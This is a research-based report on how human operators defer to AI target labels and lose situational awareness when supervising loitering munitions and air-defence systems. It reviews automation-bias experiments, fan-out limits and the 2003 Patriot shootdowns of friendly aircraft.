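The robot said it could make mistakes, but participants did not know its advice was random. When it disagreed, the students reversed their identification 58.3% of the time and the online adults 67.3%. They reversed the resulting decision about whether to kill at similar rates (61.9% and 66.7%). The students' first answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. For the online adults, it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

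The robot's physical presence and humanlike appearance mattered little. Students deferred to a life-size humanoid in the room about as much as to one on a screen. Online participants reversed 67.9% of their identifications when a talking humanoid disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. This makes the result more relevant to weapons, whose software usually displays boxes and labels.

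Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and argue that one might have expected people to disregard a robot that said it was fallible and then disagreed with them half the time. That seems a little harsh, because the participants received no feedback and could not look at the symbol again. A robot that was right 80% of the time would have disagreed with the students in four or five of the 12 trials on average, while the random robot disagreed in six, a difference hardly anyone could have noticed. The online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves (3.78 against 2.85 on a five-point scale), and deferring to it was reasonable given that belief. The experiment shows how much influence a machine of unknown quality can have over people who are unsure. It is weaker evidence that they neglected to check the robot's advice, since they had no way to check it.

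Participants showed some reluctance to kill. They were less likely to reverse their answer after identifying people as allies than after identifying them as enemies. Real operators might also resist wrong advice to strike more than wrong advice to hold fire, although participants in this experiment still usually changed their answer when the AI disagreed.

### Whether it matters that the adviser is a machine

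Holbrook and colleagues did not include a human adviser for comparison, so their participants might have deferred just as much to a person. In the aircraft experiments, which did include one, cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice, a difference that could be due to chance. In the nine-country survey, people followed a well-tested human analyst slightly more readily than a well-tested AI, but preferred the AI when both were still in testing.

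Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, compared people's reliance on AI and human guidance. The task was non-military, though one of the researchers works at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Online, 295 participants judged whether each of 80 faces was a photograph of a real person or computer-generated. Each face came with guidance attributed to either an AI or other people, and the guidance was wrong for half the faces. On average, participants' answers matched the wrong guidance on 17.9 of 40 faces when it was attributed to an AI and 16.7 when it was attributed to people, a difference that was not statistically significant.

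Some answers that matched the AI's wrong guidance would have been wrong without it, because people also make mistakes on their own. Participants in an earlier study without guidance were right about 67% of the time. At that rate, participants in this one would have given the wrong answer on about 13 of the 40 faces without guidance. The AI's wrong guidance therefore seems to have caused four or five extra errors, and its right guidance to have prevented nearly four. Overall accuracy was 66%, about the same as without guidance.

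Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, since they agreed with it more often when it was right. But people who ignored the guidance would have shown the same pattern, because they can judge faces better than chance. Right and wrong guidance shifted answers by similar amounts, which suggests that participants could not tell the two apart very well. Those who said they always used the guidance scored 62%, against 70% for those who said they never did.

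These results make it doubtful that people defer more to machines than to other people, at least in short tasks. But the same degree of deference would let a faulty program cause many more errors than a human analyst could, because the program can label thousands of vehicles a day.

### Trained personnel and senior officers

The participants in the studies described so far were civilians or students, including the cadets. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) studied 36 active-duty American personnel formally trained to find threats on the sea floor. The operators searched long sonar images for particular objects in four sessions over about 24 hours without sleep. In three of the sessions, software drew a dashed circle around possible targets, and the operators had to accept or reject each one.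 The software made errors at about the same rate as systems in service, but the researchers withheld the exact rate for security reasons.

The operators accepted 27% of the wrong cues when rested, and 21% and 23% in the two overnight sessions. They rejected between 17% and 22% of the correct ones. The rates of commission errors and rejections of good advice were therefore similar, and neither clearly changed with fatigue. The cues did not help them find more targets. Rested operators found 79.4% of the main targets with cues and 78.7% without.

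Fatigue did affect how well operators could judge their own work. Their confidence predicted slightly less well whether a detection was right, and their average confidence in false detections rose from 2.1 to 2.5 out of five. This rise is worrying for a weapon that relies on a person to notice doubtful targets.

This experiment is closer to real work than the others, since the operators knew the job, had up to three hours for each session and used realistic software, but searching for a threat on the sea floor does not involve deciding to kill anyone. Each image contained only five main targets, so each person's rate of rejecting correct cues is based on very few cues. Operators were rested in every session without cues, so Smith and colleagues cannot show that the cues kept tired operators from doing worse. Practice over the four sessions may also have hidden some of the effects of fatigue.

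Higher-ranking officers say they are wary of AI. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies the features of a description to find out which ones affect people's ratings. Each officer read about a military AI system in a large war and rated how much they trusted the system. Lushenko converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

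Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for moderately precise ones. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust fell to 0.47 when using the system killed the most civilians. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Lushenko argues that these results contradict the idea that service members defer to machines uncritically.

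These studies show that officers do not trust every system equally, but they provide little evidence of what the same officers would do with a wrong label on a screen. The descriptions gave the system's precision and the number of civilian deaths, neither of which an operator knows for certain before a strike. People's stated views of AI can also be a poor guide to how they use it. In the West Point study, attitudes to AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. In the face experiment, people who said they always used the guidance agreed with it on only about 50 of 80 faces.

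### Why the rates differ so much

The studies' main percentages are not measures of the same thing.

| Experiment | Participants | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | Answers changed after any advice, right or wrong | 23% |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets; 702 civilians | Changes to match wrong AI advice, as a share of wrong-advice trials (adjusted) | 8.3%; 18.2% |
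| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 students; 423 adults | Answers reversed when a robot disagreed at random | 58.3%; 67.3% |
| Pearson and colleagues | 295 adults | Answers matching wrong AI guidance, including people's own errors | 45% |
| Smith and colleagues | 36 trained personnel | Wrong cues accepted | 21–27% |

A fairer comparison would use the share of right answers that people give up when a machine contradicts them. No study reports this directly, but we can estimate it roughly for two of them. If first answers in the West Point study were right as often as in practice, cadets gave up about 10% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and civilians about 35%. In the drone experiments, if first answers had average accuracy in the trials where the AI disagreed, students gave up about 53% and the online adults about 70%. The range is still wide, but on this measure the young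 civilians in the aircraft task look less different from the students in the drone task.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from whether people could check the answer. Participants could compare the aircraft with a guide, at least for a few seconds, but the symbol in the drone task had disappeared. The drone participants who kept their answers had also been more confident in them at the start (about 66 out of 100) than those who changed them (about 50). A poor video link or smoke over the target could put an operator in much the same position as the drone participants.

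The machine's early record also matters. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, the AI's first ten suggestions were all right and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* Holbrook's robot likewise agreed with the students in their practice trial. The aircraft experiments gave participants only a sentence about testing, which is a much weaker reason to trust the adviser.

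In the aircraft and drone experiments, people also had to commit to an answer before seeing any advice, which tends to reduce deference. The cadets' 8.3% may therefore be lower than their rate would be with a weapon that labels vehicles as soon as they appear, even if the task were otherwise the same.

### What a task on a screen can show

These experiments are good at isolating causes, even if participants don't believe they are at war. When researchers assign wrong advice at random and accuracy falls, the advice is responsible. The same method shows that cadets respond to information about testing, and that making a robot look human adds little to its influence.

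These experiments don't show how often operators would make the same errors in combat. Participants had little to lose by being wrong. Pearson and colleagues paid everyone £5 regardless of their score, and the cadets earned a little course credit for finishing. People who care more about the result might check more carefully. But the typical cadet finished in 12 minutes, which is too short for the boredom that sets in after hours of correct prompts and could make operators check less.

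Danger could raise or lower the error rate. *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* reports an experiment in which military personnel decided whether to shoot while under threat of an electric shock. They responded sooner and with less confidence, but were no worse at telling friend from foe. The task involved no AI advice. In the drone experiments, however, the less confident participants were the ones who gave way to the AI. Fear might therefore make operators more willing to accept a machine's answer, but these studies don't establish that.

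Each participant in the advice experiments also decided alone, whereas a weapons operator may have a crew to consult and superiors to answer to. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation rather than the operator's own bias. They suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory. A cadet who rejects a wrong label at a desk might well approve it in a unit whose commander treats every rejected prompt as a lost target.

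## How operators lose track of the situation

The operator of a loitering munition has to follow a scene that changes while they are deciding, and sees it only through the munition's camera, whereas people in the experiments on AI advice judged a fixed set of facts. Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, divided situational awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. An operator can fail at any of the three even when the software gives no wrong advice.

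### What the camera leaves out

At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Human-Systems Integration Issues for UASs and Automation Technologies* (2018), Endsley explained why drone operators perceive less than pilots in a cockpit. The camera covers a narrow area, often points away from the direction of flight and gives a poor picture. Operators also struggle to work out where the aircraft is and which way it is facing. She showed US Air Force data in which uncrewed aircraft had six times the mishap rate of crewed ones. Human factors were a significant source of these mishaps.

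A narrow view is a particular problem during a dive. Suppose a munition dives steeply on a lorry at 100 metres a second, with the lorry in the centre of a picture 10 degrees wide. Five seconds before impact, the munition is 500 metres away and the picture extends about 44 metres to each side of the lorry. A bus travelling at 50 km/h that will pass the lorry at the moment of impact is still 69 metres away, outside the picture. It stays outside for the rest of the dive because the area in view shrinks as the munition gets closer. The operator could watch the screen throughout and never see the bus. A wider lens would show it, but would also make the lorry smaller and harder to identify.

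Delay and jamming make it harder for operators to keep track of the situation. If the video arrives one second late and the abort command takes another second to reach the munition, the operator cannot respond to anything that happens in the last two seconds before impact. Jamming can also freeze the picture, and an operator may not realise at once that the image of an empty road is several seconds old.

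Extra cues can help a little. In the 2024 study *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants*, crews who received cues through two senses gave about 5 to 6% more correct answers than crews who received only sounds. But a cue can draw attention only to something a sensor has already detected, and in the example, no sensor has detected the bus.

### What happened before the video began

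An operator with clear video can still misunderstand it, because the video starts when the munition arrives or when the operator switches to it. If a family walked into the building beside a lorry ten minutes before the video starts, the operator sees only a closed door. People at a roadside could be waiting for a bus or guarding a launcher, and the best evidence might be what they did half an hour ago, but some small infantry munitions cannot stay in the air that long.

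The layout of the controls can also make it harder for operators to follow the situation. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents an interface for supervising groups of drones, notes that existing systems often split the information between camera feeds, panels of flight data and flat maps. Operators have to combine these in their heads and rotate the camera's view to match the map. An operator who gets the rotation wrong may look for friendly troops on the wrong side of the road.

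An operator who has been busy with another munition also has to catch up on what happened in the meantime. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, a 2022 review, describes two aids that Scott and colleagues built for people who supervise several drones. One played back a short recording of what the operator had missed, and the other showed a timeline with the main events bookmarked. Both address this problem, but operators can miss what is happening now while they watch the recording.

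Civilians make the situation even harder to understand. Stensrud, Simonsen and colleagues (2024), in *Situation Awareness Training as a Prerequisite for Handling Complexity in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, point out that a scene becomes more complex as more unknown or civilian people and vehicles appear near a military target, though not necessarily in proportion to their number. They argue that the person and the machine then need to work together much more closely. An operator who is used to leaving the machine alone has to recognise when this is needed.

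### What the weapon will do next

To project what will happen, an operator needs to predict the behavior of the weapon as well as the people on the ground. Endsley's slides for a 2018 talk, *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, list the questions people ask when automation puzzles them: what it is doing, why it did that and what it will do next. Researchers call it an automation surprise when a machine does something its operator didn't expect. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a 2017 review, reports that problems between crews and their automation have contributed to several fatal air crashes.

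When a weapon has more than one mode, its operator can lose track of which one it is in. The Mini Harpy, for example, can wait for an operator's approval or attack a radar by itself. An operator who wrongly believes that it is waiting for approval will take the time to study a doubtful target, and the munition may attack while they are still looking.

An operator must also remember how the system responds to a lost link. Stensrud and colleagues work with Valkyrie, an experimental Norwegian system of surveillance drones. Each drone reacts by itself to a lost link, a low battery or a position outside its permitted area, and the reaction can differ from mission to mission. That is sensible engineering, but an operator can't rely on one rule. On an armed system with the same feature, an operator who wrongly remembers that a munition climbs away when it loses the link could approve an attack,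 believing that jamming would only cancel it.

### Out of the loop

In weapons classification, a Harpy in its autonomous mode is "out of the loop" because nobody approves its attacks. Human-factors researchers use the phrase for a person who has stopped following what the machine is doing. *Humanwashing* (2026) separates a control loop, through which a person can change what a machine does, from an information loop, through which they stay aware of it. When a government promises a human in the loop, it usually means only the control loop. An operator whose approval the weapon requires is in that loop, but may have fallen out of the information loop.

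*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) explains that operators who leave control to automation notice a problem later than someone who was in control. They may not know what to do about it, and they may have lost the skill to do it by hand. In one of the paper's examples, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine. The autopilot adjusted the controls to compensate, which hid the problem from the crew until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The jet then fell thousands of feet towards the Pacific before the pilots recovered it.

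In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how automation affects operators' situational awareness. Participants chose routes in a car-navigation task with help from an expert system, software that recommends options using stored rules. Endsley and Kiris compared five levels of automation, from none to full, then made the expert system fail so that participants had to choose alone. Those who had worked with more automation had lower situational awareness and took longer to decide after the failure. They had perceived about as much as the others but understood less of it. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from working on the problem to watching a machine work on it.

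This is worrying for weapons because an operator who can name everything on the screen may seem fully aware. They might report a lorry, a bus and some people without understanding how the three are related. In the experiment, the loss was smaller when operators kept some control over the decision.

The time needed to take back control could also be a serious problem. Some driving research suggests that people need around 15 seconds to regain control of a highly automated car, and up to 40 to steady it completely. A munition at 200 knots covers about 1.5 km in 15 seconds. The comparison is a little unfair because aborting a strike doesn't involve steering, but the operator still has to understand the scene before pressing the button, and understanding is what suffered in Endsley and Kiris's experiment.

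### Hours of watching

Even a person who starts out fully aware gets worse at watching over time. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps and report the rare double steps. They missed more of them after the first half hour. Researchers call this the vigilance decrement. People find it tiring to look for something that hardly ever appears, so the decline has little to do with laziness.

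A Harop loitering munition can stay in the air for nine hours. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) considers it unreasonable to expect supervisors to stay vigilant for as long as they would need to. An expert she interviewed described command centres where nothing happens for a long time and then something suddenly does, and said that people struggle to make sense of it however good the interface is.

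The decline in vigilance over time is a separate problem from being out of the loop. Even a rested operator in the first minute of a shift can misunderstand the scene, because the software has done all the work so far. Replacing operators every half hour would help with vigilance, but each new operator would not have seen what happened earlier on the road.

Puscas reports several proposals for keeping operators mentally involved. Britain's defence ministry suggested that interfaces should have operators search for particular objects or explore anomalies. Another proposal is to send messages that prompt them to check the system's status. Searching seems the better option, because people can answer a routine message without thinking.

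### More automation, worse recovery

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis to study the effects of automating more of a task. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions in each one according to which differences were statistically significant, then calculated the correlation between those ranks and the degree of automation. A correlation of +1 would mean that the outcome always rose with more automation, and −1 would mean that it always fell.

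| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

With more automation, people performed better in routine operation but worse when the automation failed. Researchers compare this to a taller tree having farther to fall, and call it the lumberjack effect.

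The results for workload and awareness are the least certain. The fall in workload was not statistically significant. Awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 experiments and rose in two, while four found no effect. The average fall in awareness was statistically significant only because the team tested for a fall rather than for a change in either direction. The team also counted some omission and commission errors as signs of poor awareness, so part of the average fall (−0.29) may be automation bias.

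Onnasch and colleagues found that the trade-off was strongest when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. Among the experiments that covered this step, the correlation with recovery was −0.90. For a weapon, it would be the step from software that labels a lorry as a launcher to software that recommends attacking it first. The evidence for basing a design rule on this step is thin, because only two of the six experiments behind the comparison measured recovery, and Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey had worked on both.

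Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study control rooms, doubt more broadly that such experiments can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system, because they consider the behaviour of these systems essentially unpredictable. A targeting crew managing several munitions over jammed links against an enemy that adapts seems to be working with such a system. The objection weakens any precise forecast, but it gives no reason to expect operators in combat to recover better than students in an experiment.

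Other results are mostly consistent with this. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a simulated attack task with 12 pilots. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer located and identified the target but they released the weapon themselves than when the computer did everything. They also made smaller tracking errors with either form of automation than without any. Keeping the release manual therefore seems to have kept the pilots more alert, though faster responses on a monitoring task do not show that they would notice a civilian.

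In the armoured-vehicle study, crews' eyelids opened 1.4 mm less and their pupils were slightly smaller under high automation. The researchers took this as a sign that crews had relaxed, but eye measurements are an indirect measure of what the crews knew. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the same pattern in office work, where programmers who supervise AI coding agents become so distant from the code that they struggle to find and fix even simple faults.

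### How many munitions one person can supervise

The more munitions an operator has, the longer each one goes unwatched. Researchers estimate the largest number that a person can handle, known as the fan-out, from two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a munition can be left alone, and interaction time (IT) is how long it needs from the operator when they return to it. The basic formula is

N = NT/IT + 1

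Suppose each munition can be left unattended for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. While the first is unattended, the operator has time for three others, for a total of four.

This assumes that the operator knows what is going on the moment they switch to a new video. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, and her colleagues added waiting time (WT), which includes the time a munition waits while the operator regains awareness:

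N = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If the operator in the example needs 30 seconds to catch up with each munition, every visit takes 60 seconds instead of 30. N falls from 4 to 2.5, so in practice this person can supervise two munitions, even though the weapons, the software and the time needed for each decision have not changed.

Both numbers are upper limits. In the first example, an operator with four munitions spends 30 seconds on each in every two minutes, which leaves no free time. Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested a similar job in 2007 with 42 US Navy personnel, who redirected simulated missiles in flight. Performance and situational awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with eight or 12, and the results suggested that people do worse once they are busy more than about 70% of the time. Applying that limit to the first example reduces the four munitions to 2.8, before allowing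 any time to catch up.

For one person to effectively control ten Warmates, as WB Group claims is possible, neglect time must be nine times interaction time. If each Warmate needs 30 seconds of attention, the operator must be able to leave it alone for four and a half minutes. If the operator needs another 30 seconds to catch up on each one, the time rises to nine minutes. This seems quite possible while the munitions circle over an empty holding area, and ten is within the range that the Navy personnel managed.

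During an attack, an operator who is supposed to abort if a bus arrives must monitor the diving munition continuously, so NT is zero and the formula gives N = 1. WB Group's claim could therefore be true of ten Warmates in a holding pattern but badly wrong for ten that are finding targets on a busy road, and "effectively control" could refer to either situation.

The formula also uses averages, but targets often arrive together. If a convoy drives into view, all ten munitions prompt the operator at once, and each check takes 30 seconds, the last prompt waits four and a half minutes. In that time, a vehicle moving at 60 km/h travels 4.5 km. An operator who sees the queue growing will be tempted to spend only five seconds on each prompt, which reduces IT and raises the calculated fan-out. A fan-out based on how quickly operators actually approve targets could therefore be higher because they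 skipped the checks.

The software won't necessarily limit how many munitions one operator controls. Stensrud and colleagues write that neither the drones' software nor the ground station sets a hard maximum on the number of Valkyrie drones in use at once, and that the basic screen layout stays the same as more join. Because this describes only what the equipment can handle, someone still has to measure NT, IT and WT for real operators under mission-like conditions before deciding how many munitions to give each one.

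### Distrusting the machine without being able to contradict it

Poor awareness makes people rely on the machine more. An operator who has just switched to a munition's video and doesn't know what happened earlier has only the machine's label to judge by. Accepting the label is easier than catching up, but operators who don't catch up know even less when the next prompt comes. Endsley argues that people need situational awareness to know how much to trust a machine, because they must judge whether it is working, receiving good data and operating in conditions it can handle. An operator who doesn't know that dust has covered half the lens has no reason to trust the label less than usual.

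However, the two problems can occur separately. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions could see the whole mammogram, so better awareness of the image would not have helped them much. The participants in Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiment could not look at the symbol again, so some may have doubted the robot's answer but had nothing to check it against.

A weapons operator who distrusts a label but cannot check it has no good option. Suppose they know that the software often mistakes lorries for launchers, and the video is too blurred to show what this vehicle is carrying. Approving the strike may kill a lorry driver, but rejecting every label they cannot confirm will let real launchers escape, which looks to an observer like algorithm aversion. The operator needs a better picture, a second munition's view or more time. More scepticism would not help, because they already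 doubt the label.

The two problems therefore need different remedies. Showing operators examples of the software's mistakes may reduce over-reliance, but it won't help them see a bus outside the camera's frame. A wider view can bring the bus into the frame, but an operator who has stopped looking will still miss it. After a wrong strike, investigators would need to know what was on the screen and where the operator was looking to tell which problem had occurred.

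### When automation improves awareness

Automation can also help operators see more. A person who has to keep an aircraft level, steer it and point its camera has little attention left for what the camera shows. Puscas describes research on reconnaissance drones whose operators wanted to "fly the camera", so designers removed direct control of roll, pitch and yaw. Giving those controls back would probably not improve targeting decisions.

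In research on being out of the loop, Kaber and Endsley had 30 students eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen, using ten levels of automation. Students overlooked the most boxes when they did everything by hand. They did best when they chose the strategy and the computer carried it out, and got worse when the computer also helped to plan. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber reported that automating the decision part of such a task could raise awareness, although people recovered from failures better when they still helped to carry the task out. This partly conflicts with the advice to leave decisions to people. Both experiments that showed higher awareness in a 2014 meta-analysis came from Endsley and Kaber.

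Driving research suggests why the results vary so much. De Winter, Happee, Martens and Stanton (2014) reviewed studies of automated cars and found that drivers could become more aware of their surroundings than people driving by hand if they had a reason to look for things. Drivers who turned to other activities, such as watching a film, became less aware. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies found drivers looked away from the road much more with partial automation switched on, while others did not.

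The other argument for these weapons is that they can loiter. Unlike a shell, a munition that can circle for hours gives its operator time to watch who comes and goes, ask a colleague and choose a moment when the road is empty. An operator who can abort until seconds before impact also has a chance to correct a mistake, which the crew of an ordinary rocket launcher does not. Compared with shells and rockets, a loitering munition with a working video link probably gives people better awareness of the target, even with the gaps described above.

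More time does not guarantee a better understanding, though. In August 2021, American forces in Kabul followed a white Toyota by drone for about eight hours, interpreted the driver's ordinary errands as preparations for an attack, and destroyed the car with a missile. The strike killed the driver, who was an aid worker, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. US Air Force investigators attributed the mistake to confirmation bias, among other errors.

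The benefit also depends on what armies do with the attention that automation frees. An operator who no longer has to fly their one munition can study the road instead. But if commanders then give that operator four more munitions, the freed attention goes to switching between screens, and the operator may know less about each target than before.

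## Air defence shootdowns: the Patriot in 2003 and the USS Vincennes in 1988

Air-defence crews were approving or stopping machine-selected attacks long before loitering munitions became common. Three of their worst mistakes led to official inquiries into what the screens showed, who gave which order and how long the decision took. Two involved the Patriot, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the third, the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

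A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van. Its software tracks and classifies objects in the air and can attack them in two modes. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the system for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. In both modes, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

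### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry, describes the loss of the second one. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the Tornado, which had just begun to descend towards its base. The software matched the aircraft's flight path to that of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals as the Harpy does. The crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically. They received no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

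The board's summary does not name the engagement mode, but it describes a crew deciding whether to fire, which suggests semi-automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues write that a person confirmed a misidentified track in some of the 2003 incidents. The crew apparently needed no order from above, because the rules of engagement let a battery fire in self-defence.

The board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, puts it at less than ten seconds. The two estimates may be measured from different moments. The board's deserves more weight because its members had witness statements from both countries, whereas Hawley mentions his figure in passing. The difference matters because a crew could make a radio call in a minute but probably not in ten seconds.

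The crew could have checked the symbol in three ways, none of them very good:

- IFF: the battery could query aircraft in an encrypted mode, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that its own crew could not see. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power would presumably not have answered in that mode either.
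- Headquarters: the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider air picture.
- Waiting: the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed the crew.

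The IFF check was also less independent than it looked, because the software already used a missing reply as one of its criteria for identifying a hostile missile. A missing reply therefore seemed to confirm a label that it had helped to produce.

US Central Command attributed the mistake to the transponder, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and found no negligence by the crew. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot and its use. One was that the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to include a Tornado coming in to land.

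### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado's loss, some Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second check before each attack.

On 2 April, a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, whom CBS News named that month. Hawley gives the sequence:

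1. Radar interference created a track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. No such missile existed.
2. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted the batteries to prepare, not to fire.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director did not know or had forgotten.
4. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.
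5. Near the expected meeting point, the Patriot missile switched on its own seeker to look for the ballistic missile, and found the F/A-18.

In automatic mode, the system needed only a hostile track and a ready launcher to fire. It already had the track, so the order to ready the launchers met the remaining condition. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have readied the launchers and left the decision to fire for later. Keeping the launchers on standby had put a person back in the loop, but through a control that also had a routine, harmless use.

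Hawley gives no decision time for this case, but describes ballistic missile engagements as too fast for people to take part in directly. The director could have asked which mode the batteries were in before giving the order, but after the launch the only remedy was to abort.

Central Command's investigators concluded instead that two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, according to a December 2004 *Washington Post* article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. In Hawley's version, nobody misidentified the F/A-18, because the crews were looking at a false track and may never have known that the aircraft was there. His version explains more, including how a fighter could seem to move like a ballistic missile. If it is right, checking the aircraft's identity more carefully would not have helped, because the crews had no reason to look for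 an aircraft.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, responded immediately in 2003 by withdrawing the batteries' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This ruled out further mistakes of the same kind but left too little time to stop most ballistic missiles, although Iraq happened not to fire any more. The Army later replaced the standby practice with a setting called Weapon Safe, which, as Hawley explains in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement.

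### Two engagements in eleven

US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the invasion. Nine were successful attacks on ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Friendly aircraft were therefore hit in 18% of engagements, but 11 engagements are too few to estimate the risk precisely. If every engagement carried the same risk, the 95% confidence interval would be about 2% to 52%. The risk probably varied, since units changed their procedures after the first shootdown and the second happened in a different way.

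The share also depends heavily on the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles in the air. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles, according to Defense Science Board figures reported by SpaceNews. That is more than 4,500 friendly sorties per missile. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, although the risk was higher for aircraft that flew within range of a Patriot. Friendly aircraft can make up almost a fifth of the targets even when the risk to each one is low, as with the "95% accurate" software on a quiet road.

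Counting only launches leaves out near misses. Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16 as well.

### The Patriot Vigilance project

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how the Army had got into this position. In his email, he described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and his colleagues spent the summer and autumn reading the inquiries' documents, interviewing people and watching crews train. Their work became known as the Patriot Vigilance project.

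Hawley traces the shootdowns to decisions that others had made long before the war:

- Designers automated what they could and left the operator to deal with the rest. Nobody worked out what the rest was, or whether a person could do it.
- Operational tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft. Developers did not fully fix the fault, and the warnings did not reach operators' training or procedures.
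- The Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".
- Crews practised drills by rote and passed by performing them correctly, so they seemed ready for combat without having practised judging doubtful tracks.
- The Army put inexperienced people in key positions in the control van and at battalion level.

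A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of the Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot worked at lower altitudes, where there were more objects and they were much easier to confuse with one another.

The Defense Science Board, an independent panel that advises the US defence secretary, similarly found that the Patriot had too much autonomy and that operators had learned to trust the software. It asked for more human control and for training with "unbriefed surprises". It also stressed that coalition IFF equipment had "performed very poorly", as it had in earlier exercises, and that data links were so limited that a battery could be "very much alone". The board nevertheless called the Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success".

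Hawley's account is persuasive, but his team had no comparison group, and crews with the same equipment, culture and training also made the nine successful engagements. He had warned the Army about automatic operation in an unpublished paper in 1992, so his concern was not hindsight, but the team may have looked hardest for causes he already suspected. The best support for his account came from an Army test of new Patriot software in about 2006, in which attacks on friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still common. If errors recur after the software and the crew have changed, the individuals involved in 2003 are unlikely to be the main explanation.

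### Bias or obedience

Hawley calls the crews' behaviour automation bias, but he also writes that they did what the Army had trained them to do. Both can be true. A warning about over-reliance might help operators who have slipped into it, but it would help much less for those whose instructors and commanders demand it.

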